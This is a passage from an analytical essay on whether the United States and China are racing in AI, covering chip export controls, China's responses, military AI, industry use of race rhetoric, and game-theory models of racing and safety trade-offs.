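China's most obvious reactions to American export controls were export controls of its own. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted more chipmaking tools and a type of memory chip that AI processors need. The next day the Chinese Commerce Ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in a notice that named the country in its title. Officials must have drafted the notice beforehand and waited for the Americans to act.

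A similar exchange followed in autumn 2025. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced that foreign goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics, would need licences. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The two governments reacted to each other over more than one round, which their AI strategies never do. But each was restricting the other's supplies, and we can't tell from that whether either put more into AI.

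The reaction in China's chip industry was slower and probably more important. Chan traces Chinese chipmaking efforts back decades, and in 2014 the government set a goal of leading in every major part of the industry by 2030. He argues that two sets of American controls then "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The first, under Trump, cut the Chinese company Huawei off from the Taiwanese factories that made its chips and stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. The second, under Biden, came in 2022 and 2023.

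China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, calls for "extraordinary measures" on chips and other core technologies. Its timing is weak evidence of a reaction to the United States, since China has published such plans on a regular cycle since the 1950s. Chan reads the phrase as a response to US export controls. Xi would probably have wanted Chinese chips even without the controls. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), David Edelman of MIT asks whether Xi could have won support at home for such an expensive programme without them, and says we may never know.

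Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market is a popular measure that overstates the response. Chan reports that they had nearly 41 percent of the market in 2025, while Nvidia had 90 percent or more before 2023. A ban raises the local share even if local factories produce no more chips. If Nvidia sells 90 chips and Chinese companies sell 10, blocking 75 of Nvidia's chips raises the Chinese share from 10 percent to 40 percent. Production is better evidence. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000. Chinese manufacturers also aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years, though they have to use older machines that waste more chips and cost more per chip.

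### The chips China did not want

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip far better than those it could sell there before, in return for a quarter of the revenue. This tested what the Chinese government wanted, because a government trying to match American computing power as fast as possible would have let its companies buy all they could get.

The Chinese government restricted purchases instead. In July 2026 it decided to let companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that the aim was to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training models and that self-sufficiency remained the priority. *H200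 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when the first deliveries arrived in August, companies still had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China. By early November hundreds of thousands of H200s were in Hong Kong without import permits, according to the Russian news site CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026).

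So the Chinese government gave up computing power in the short run to protect the market for domestic chips. It also had security concerns about American hardware, and may have wanted to show that it could not be placated with second-best chips. None of these motives fits a government that measures its effort against this year's American total. The offer lapsed on 17 November, when Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling H200s to China, according to *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026), from another Russian site, ServerNews.

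A day earlier the Commerce Department had announced a rule on chips that Chinese companies use remotely, through data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H200s reach the limit. According to James, a single Chinese company was allowed up to 100,000. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies there.

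The press release from BIS (2026), the bureau that issued the rule, does not mention China, but the rule's country list makes clear that China is the target. The rule responds to something Chinese companies had been doing for years, not to a new move by their government. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the rule also followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to Megaspeed's former head. These events explain the rule's timing better than anything that happened in Beijing that month.

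China's Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures" the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures only if the United States were to "insist on going its own way", and specified none, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This was much milder than its overnight reply in December 2024. Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen two days later, which gave both governments a reason to wait.

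### What Chinese developers did

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure a Chinese reaction to the controls. It studies programmers on GitHub, a website where developers share code and can "fork" a project, which means copying it to their own account to use or change. Jin and colleagues counted each project's weekly forks in the five weeks before and after each of four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

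After these events, language-model projects gained 143 extra forks a week per thousand projects among developers the study associates with China, compared with 12 among those it associates with the United States. The gap was widest around the export controls. Jin and colleagues also compared these projects with others unrelated to language models, to account for changes that affected all of GitHub.

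The result fits the idea that developers who may lose access to foreign chips and services turn to software that they can run and modify themselves. But there are serious problems with the measurement:

- **Country.** The study guesses where developers are from the time of day. It assigns every fork up to and including hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's public records use universal time, so the "Chinese" hours probably include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Mixing in some Americans would make a real difference between the two countries look smaller. But the extra forks could also have come from Germany or India.
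- **Holidays.** The study measures changes from the week before each event. If it counts weeks from the day of the event, the baseline for October 2022 falls almost entirely in China's National Day holiday. Forks would have risen the following week without any export controls. The comparison with other projects should remove some of this effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that adjustment.
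- **Other events.** The image generator Stable Diffusion came out two weeks after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek's V3 model came out three weeks after the controls of December 2024. Either could have set off a wave of forking.

Even if the estimate is right, it shows what developers did, not what the Chinese government decided. Forking is free, takes a few seconds and needs no official approval. The government also supported open software before the chip controls escalated. Jin and colleagues point to the Internet Plus strategy of 2015 and the five-year plan of 2021, which made open source part of national digital policy. They note that both countries also had policies favouring open-source AI before the escalation. But the 2021 plan came after the United States cut Huawei off from parts of Google's Android system, so earlier American restrictions may have contributed to it.

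Jin and colleagues also found that, after the 2022 controls, the number of Chinese papers on efficient AI, which includes methods such as compressing models or running them on phones, rose relative to the number of American ones. They interpret this as a change in emphasis, but they compared numbers of papers, not the share of each country's AI papers that were about efficiency. For example, if that share stays at a tenth in both countries, and total output grows from 1,000 papers to 2,000 in China and from 1,000 to 1,200 in America, China goes from level to 80 efficiency papers ahead without changing its emphasis. Chinese AI research was growing quickly in those years, so overall growth probably explains some of the increase.

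The rest of the study traces how open models spread. Chinese developers copied American models and American developers copied Chinese ones at similar rates just after release, though copying continued for longer in China. Researchers in the two countries mention Chinese models about equally often. Chinese models rarely appear in American patents, which Jin and colleagues attribute partly to companies' caution about disclosing that they use them. Open models were therefore moving between the two countries in both directions while the governments were trying to separate their chip supplies.

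### Whether China is running a different race

Several analysts argue that China has different AI goals from the United States. Chan testified that the Chinese government aims to use AI throughout the economy rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. He describes Chinese races to make models efficient, get people to use them, and put AI into physical machines such as robots and cars. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) similarly emphasises models that are cheap, open and easy to export.

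China does not appear to be trying to match American investment in AI. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025. The four biggest American data centre companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. The Chinese government also left Nvidia H200 chips in a warehouse, which it would not have done if it were trying to keep up.

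China's interest in adoption is mostly not a reaction to the United States. It goes back to Internet Plus, and the 2017 plan already aimed to bring AI into many industries. The focus on efficiency is more of a reaction, because the American ban on advanced chips left Chinese companies little choice. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban, not a lack of money. Chan describes several ways of getting more out of scarce chips, such as activating only part of a model for each word and storing its numbers less precisely. American companies use these methods too, but they are much more central for Chinese ones. He adds that Chinese companies have also trained their models on the outputs of better American ones, which also helps compensate for a lack of computing power.

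The idea that the United States and China are running different races has limits. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that surveys conflict on whether China is ahead in using AI. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China can pursue the most advanced models and wide use at the same time. China's chip programme also aims to match American scale eventually. Chinese companies are working with fewer chips today while their suppliers build the capacity to produce many more. If the suppliers succeed, the difference between the two countries' approaches could shrink quickly.

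On this evidence, the strongest influence is that of American export controls on China's chipmaking and its mineral controls. China also influences American policy, but in a different way. Its ambitions and military modernisation persuaded American officials to restrict its supplies, and the Action Plan devotes a few lines to its open models. There is little sign that American data centre spending rises because Chinese spending does. In the Brookings podcast, Chan attributes the American spending to a race among American companies to reach AGI first. Edelman thinks that American officials more often use the race with China to justify policies afterwards, while in China the race is a more genuine motive. R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026), a short commentary, describes American policy on Chinese AI as arbitrary and ad hoc, which one would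 not expect if the government were responding to each Chinese move.

### Military AI

A true arms race is most likely between armed forces, because they plan against each other and buy similar weapons. They also name their rivals much more freely in their documents. The Pentagon's first AI strategy, published in February 2019, cited Chinese and Russian investment in military AI as a reason to move faster. China's defence white paper that July said "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority.

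Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized" war to follow mechanized war, fought with tanks and aircraft, and "informationized" war, fought with networks and precision weapons. In intelligentized war, AI would help commanders decide faster than the enemy, and swarms of cheap drones would do much of the fighting. Xi made pursuing it official policy in October 2017, when he told the Communist Party congress to speed up military intelligentization.

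Much of this writing developed in response to American plans. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to use robotics and autonomy to overcome Chinese and Russian gains in conventional weapons, and Chinese officers studied it closely. In 2021 the Chinese military began discussing "multi-domain precision warfare", which would use AI and a shared network to find weak points in an enemy's forces. This concept closely resembles an American project to connect every sensor and weapon in one network, and the resemblance is specific enough to be good evidence of influence. Sam Bresnick of the think tank CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese military journal articles and found in 2024 that many of their authors believed China was behind the United States and worried about whether China's AI would be reliable in battle.

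The American side has reacted too. In August 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. She said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The programme used cheap drones to counter expensive ships instead of matching them. It delivered only hundreds of drones by the deadline. But the war in Ukraine also showed every army what cheap drones could do, so both countries would probably have bought more of them after 2022 even without watching each other.

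Budgets should show how strong the reactions are, but the figures are poor. The $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomy in the 2026 fiscal year breaks down as follows:

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft | $9.4 billion |
| Uncrewed ships and boats | $1.7 billion |
| Software and integration across these systems | $1.2 billion |
| Underwater systems | $0.7 billion |
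| Ground vehicles | $0.2 billion |
| AI and automation technology alone | $0.2 billion |

The Pentagon had reported requesting $1.8 billion for AI in each of the two previous years, but those figures covered a different category, so comparing them would be misleading. For China, CSET researchers found 343 AI-related contracts in military purchasing records from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They thought this was about the same as American spending at the time. Their estimate covers only one year and contracts that were not secret, so it can't show whether Chinese spending rises when American spending does.

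Scharre warned that armed forces can also compete by testing less. In its strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment (AI that does not reliably do what its operators intend). A Chinese general who reads that has a reason to cut testing as well. Edelman worries about a downed aircraft or a misfiring air defence system that neither side can explain, because neither understands what its own AI did. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but such a promise does not set how much testing either side must do before fielding a system.

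## Domestic causes that look like a reaction to a rival

American officials cite China as a reason for much of their AI policy. But a government can name a rival to justify something that its companies, ministries or voters already wanted. In Richardson's model, ky is a country's reaction to its rival and g covers motives that do not depend on the rival, so taking official justifications at face value risks mistaking g for ky.

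Suppose a government adds 10 units of AI spending a year, leaving drag aside, and its rival has 25. If k, the amount it adds for each unit the rival has, is 0.2 and g, the amount it adds regardless of the rival, is 5, then half of the addition is a reaction. If k is zero and g is 10, none of it is. The budgets are identical in both cases, and the speeches probably are too. The difference would show if intelligence officers discovered that the rival has only 10 units. In the first case the government should cut its yearly addition to 7, while in the second it would still add 10 and justify it differently.

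The Manhattan Project shows how motives can change. The United States started it largely for fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found that the German programme was years behind. By then the United States had built most of the project's factories and was still fighting Japan, and the project carried on. Apparently only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, resigned because of the news.

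A pretext is different from a mistaken belief. If a lobbyist persuades a minister that the rival has 50 units when it has 25, the minister is still reacting to the rival. Better information should change the minister's policy, but it would not change a policy for which the rival was only an excuse.

### How American companies used the race

In the April 2026 working paper *When the chips are down*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how American technology companies used the idea of a race with China to promote policies they wanted. Liu sets out much of the evidence in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

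Technology executives were already citing competition with China in 2017. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was in trouble over its handling of users' data, told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China.

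In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the planned AI Action Plan, including in every proposal. It cited China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright limits on training data. Each proposal may have merit, but since OpenAI gave the same reason for all of them, competition with China probably wasn't why it wanted them in the first place.

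Companies that warned about China also stood to win government contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. CSET had estimated that the two countries spent about the same on military AI in 2020, although Wang may have been counting something else. Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

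This is good evidence that companies used the argument, but weaker evidence that it worked. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but he mainly objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. In 2025, the Senate went against much of the industry when it voted almost unanimously against a ban on state AI laws. Politicians in both parties also have their own reasons to sound tough on China. At a Senate hearing that year, Abiri notes, a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both said they wanted to beat China, while Altman asked for regulation that "does not slow us down".

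Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, has criticised race rhetoric since at least 2018 and favours cooperation with China on safety. Hashim edits Transformer, and Liu is a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center. Both organisations receive funding from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which is Transformer's main funder. The foundation has also funded CSET and RAND, which Liu names among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The funding does not seem to have softened the article, since Liu criticises several of the foundation's grantees and discloses the connection.

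*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed 62 academic publications that used the phrase, along with major policy documents. Critics in this literature also say that American companies exaggerate the Chinese threat to avoid regulation and obtain public money, though some of them accept that many people who talk of an AI cold war sincerely believe in it.

### One race, two chip policies

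American companies have used the race with China to argue for opposite policies on chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants tighter export controls because he thinks China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, similarly argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less reason to develop its own.

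Each company's position suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want to buy them. But companies that agree China is a rival can still sincerely disagree about how to beat it. The controls pushed China to build up its own chip industry, as Nvidia had warned, and also left Chinese developers short of computing power, as Amodei had hoped.

The October 2022 export controls are the hardest American policy to attribute to commercial lobbying, because American chip companies lost a large market. Liu cites reporting that traces the controls to a few officials who had worked at CSET or in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. These officials seem to have acted out of conviction. They may have overestimated China's interest in AGI, but even then the controls would be a reaction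 to a mistaken belief, not a pretext.

The reversal under Trump looks less like a reaction to China. DeepSeek's success in 2025 suggested that Chinese developers were closer than Americans had thought, yet the administration allowed Nvidia to sell them better chips. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* treats the change as a sign of inconsistent aims. There had been more change among the American officials than in China. Several of Trump's AI appointees came from venture capital or technology companies, and Nvidia was among the companies that each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the Action Plan still promised to win the race while chip sales resumed.

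Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI is a clearer case of a justification added afterwards. Trump repealed the order on the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, and his party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous July. David Sacks later said that R1 showed Trump had been right to repeal it.

In September 2026, when Amodei and others called for slower development, American politicians cited China again. Trump refused, saying that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its edge (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Both articles appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making American policy look irrational,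 though the remarks come from Reuters. In 2025 a strong Chinese model was a reason to have fewer rules, and in 2026 an American lead was a reason not to add any. A government could consistently hold both views, since a small gap is worrying and a lead is worth protecting. But if it chooses the same policy whether the news about its rival is good or bad, it is probably choosing that policy for other reasons.

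### What the Chinese government says it wants

China's AI Plus guidelines do not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. They are meant to raise productivity and growth and to help the country cope with an ageing population. China's population has been shrinking since 2022, so it would benefit from factories and care homes that need fewer workers even if the United States had no AI industry. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke add that the government wants AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports, and that most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close.

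In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the phrase may refer to something fairly ordinary. In the newspaper *People's Daily*, the government's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

Even the 2017 plan looks less ambitious in its details. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely notes that the plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. One forecast put the world market that year at $827 billion, so meeting the target would have given China less than a quarter of it. This comparison omits the plan's separate target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries, but neither target suggests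 that officials expected a machine that could do nearly all human work.

The Chinese government may also use its rivalry with America for domestic purposes. He and Heeks cite the scholar Jinghan Zeng, who argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. This is in tension with Edelman's view that the race is a more genuine motive in China than in America. If Zeng is right, Chinese officials who mention American competition may be trying to persuade provincial governments to spend money.

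### The case that China is racing

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, treated the race to AGI as a fact. The first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reports. The commission described the two countries as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that the United States had to get there first.

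Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report and found none. The few mentions of AGI were all in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. The commission may have seen classified evidence that it could not publish. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the Pentagon.

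The commission's recommendation resembled an argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published five months earlier. In Situational Awareness he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage". According to Lawfare, he expected AGI as soon as 2027 and was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

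Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a long lead could use part of it to work on safety. For example, if the United States were 12 months ahead, it could stop for six months at the most dangerous point and still finish first, which a one-month lead would not allow.

Aschenbrenner expected China's government to "wake up" to AGI later, so he could be right even if China is not racing today. The United States would then be reacting to China in advance, as the superpowers may have reacted to each other in the Cold War.

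Rendall and colleagues object more convincingly that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack while the United States built something that might disarm it, and that an American government with a long lead would use that lead to work on safety. The Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. In a comment that Lovely reprints, the essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead before China, now thoroughly alarmed, caught up.

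Chinese companies do want to build AGI, as the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said. Liu replies that they invest far less than American companies, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. That comparison overstates the gap, because Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year, though on cloud computing as well as AI. Liu also notes that some leading Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body and cannot come from larger language models alone. But their disagreement is about how to build AGI, and one of them, Zhu Songchun, runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

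A secret government programme might also leave little public trace, as the original Manhattan Project did. The lack of evidence is more reassuring if such a programme would be hard to hide. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that one exists. Seeing no signs of it should lower that estimate to about 5 percent if a real programme would have had an 80 percent chance of leaving visible signs by now, but only to about 17 percent if it would have had a 20 percent chance.

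A crash programme to build AGI would probably be fairly hard to hide. With current methods it would need enormous numbers of chips, and China is short of them, so its companies would notice if the state took theirs. Liu finds no concerted move to bring computing power under central control. The Chinese government also limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would be odd if it were rushing to build AGI. A smaller research effort would be much easier to hide.

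These domestic causes do not rule out a wider rivalry. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) calls technology the central front in competition between the United States and China. He helped to put the chip controls in place as Biden's national security adviser, so he has an interest in defending them, but China's bans on mineral exports support his claim. Still, two governments can compete hard over chips and minerals without both trying to build superintelligence.

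### How three powers describe each other

Official documents show how governments want others to see the competition. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compares 81 documents that the United States, China and the EU published between 2016 and mid-2023. It treats each power's documents as a story with a setting, characters and a plot.

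| | Setting | Other powers | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Competitive and often confrontational | China is the main competitor and a threat; Europe is a like-minded but difficult partner | Win the race, or at least don't lose it |
| China | Competitive, with more about the economy and society than about military uses | The United States is, by implication, the leader; the EU is a regulator and possible market | Catch up with the United States, pass it and become an AI superpower by 2030 |
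| EU | Fiercely competitive, with more room for cooperation | The United States is both competitor and partner; China is a systemic rival | Become competitive, as one leader among several, through trustworthy AI |

Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that Americans constructed almost all of the story in which China is racing to *superintelligence*. That can be true even though the table lists overtaking the United States as a Chinese aim, because China could be trying to lead the world in AI by 2030 without racing to superintelligence. The aim is difficult to reconcile with the broader claim that Americans invented the whole race.

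Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues suggest that all three powers may also be seeking status. Richardson included the wish for prestige in g, because a country can want an impressive army whatever its neighbours have. But if status depends on being first, a country has to do more whenever its rival does, and the wish for prestige becomes part of the reaction. *How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) emphasises older stories about national identity and the proper role of government, which would shape AI policy even if no rival did anything new.

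The 81-text study used only public documents, which may leave out military aims, especially in China. The documents also predate DeepSeek's rise and the Action Plan. A study of what governments write cannot show whether they would have spent less if they had described their rivals differently.

### How a false belief can start a real race

In the late 1950s American defence officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Lovely reports that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. By late 1961 Kennedy's officials knew the gap did not exist, but they still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. So the American build-up had domestic causes as well as Soviet ones, including the air force's request for many more missiles.

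The Soviet Union then built missiles much faster, and by about 1970 it had more of them than the United States. McNamara said in his 1967 speech that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one, which fears of a large Soviet missile force had helped to cause. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to build, such as its humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

Richardson's model shows how this can happen. In the earlier case, k and l are 0.2 and both countries settle at 50. If the first country always thinks its rival has 50 units more than it really does, it adds 0.2 × 50, or 10 units, to its yearly effort, just as if g had doubled from 10 to 20. It then settles at about 83. The rival, which sees the first country accurately, reacts and settles at about 67. That rise of about 17 units makes a third of the imagined excess real. If the rival did not react, it would stay at 25 and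 none of the excess would become real.

Whether a false belief about AI comes true therefore depends on what China reacts to. It has shown little sign of matching American spending, but it reacted strongly to the chip controls. Biden officials reportedly told Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning at AI. Even if they overestimated how much the Chinese government wanted AGI, their controls gave China a strong reason to build a larger chip industry, which would help it pursue AGI if it later chose to.

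Talk of an AI race can also do harm before anyone increases spending. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the story of a race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites their warning, adds that a race, whether real or only a story, makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely.

In July 2025, just as the White House published its Action Plan, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai say that the plan's first line, on the race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it suggests that American talk of a race could weaken the people in China who most want to avoid one.

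## What the pattern of responses means for racing and restraint

Developers who fear losing a race may skip safety work to save time. How strongly competitors respond to each other largely determines how serious this danger is and whether one country can reduce it by holding back.

### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team's skill at building AI, called its capability, is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level.

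A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 - e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, each thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is the set of safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own. It depends on what the teams know:

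- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams.
- If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses c/(1 + e(n - 1)).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader can afford at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With any more safety than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

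Safety is capped at 1 throughout. The table shows the average chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2, so differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as abandoning safety altogether.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

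More teams make a disaster more likely because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so gives up less by making its own victory riskier. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a disaster also becomes more likely when teams know how they compare with each other. A team that knows it is behind can win only by taking risks, and stronger teams then have to take more risks to stay ahead.

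The teams in this model could be companies rather than countries. Chan argues that the American race is mainly between American companies. If so, five companies could create more danger than two governments would, whatever China did.

The result about knowledge differs from the earlier finding that better information could stop a Richardson race because each government in that race greatly overestimated its rival, and the truth would have calmed it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, nobody has an exaggerated fear to correct. Whether openness helps therefore depends on whether governments currently think their rivals are further ahead than they really are.

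The model simplifies the race by assuming that it happens once, that the teams can't negotiate, and that safety work never helps anyone win. In practice, a reliable AI system may sell better than an unreliable one, and an army may refuse to buy a system it cannot control.

### When each side would rather hold back

Abiri's "mutually assured deregulation" is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by loosening its rules whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each country prefers restraint if the other does too, but would rather race than hold back alone. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

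The chance of a disaster can turn one game into the other. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The table shows one country's payoffs, first with no chance of a disaster and then with a 40 percent chance of one if either country races.

| Chance of disaster | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hold back | 60 | 20 |
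| None | Race | 80 | 40 |
| 40% | Hold back | 60 | 12 |
| 40% | Race | 48 | 24 |

If there is no chance of a disaster, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 40 percent, a country whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 60 by also holding back and 48 by racing. The game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds 25 percent.

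The two games need different solutions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back won't work without a penalty for breaking it. In the stag hunt with a 40 percent chance of disaster, each country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back too, so reassurance may be enough.

Governments act on how risky they believe AI is. If American officials think the chance of disaster is 5 percent and Chinese officials think it is 40 percent, the Americans will race, and the Chinese will expect that and race too. Evidence about the danger could therefore do more to encourage restraint than another promise, if both sides accept that evidence.

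Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree on several of these questions in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and Perry World House. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments can only guess what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the danger, and that companies are already cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports Brundage on corner-cutting, but it does not cover wars that start from a wrong guess, which are Kreps's main concern.

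James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably, and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions. Losing the race would then be less terrible, which raises the stag hunt payoff for a country that holds back alone. If that payoff were 30 instead of 12, holding back would be the better choice whatever its rival did.

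Checking that a rival is holding back is harder. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in an arms control "dead zone" because military and civilian systems are so similar that inspectors would have to look into each country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading governments and companies form a cartel whose standards would make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware. That could help with drones, but it would do little about a civilian company building a very powerful general model, which is what worries Rendall and colleagues.

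### What one country gains by holding back

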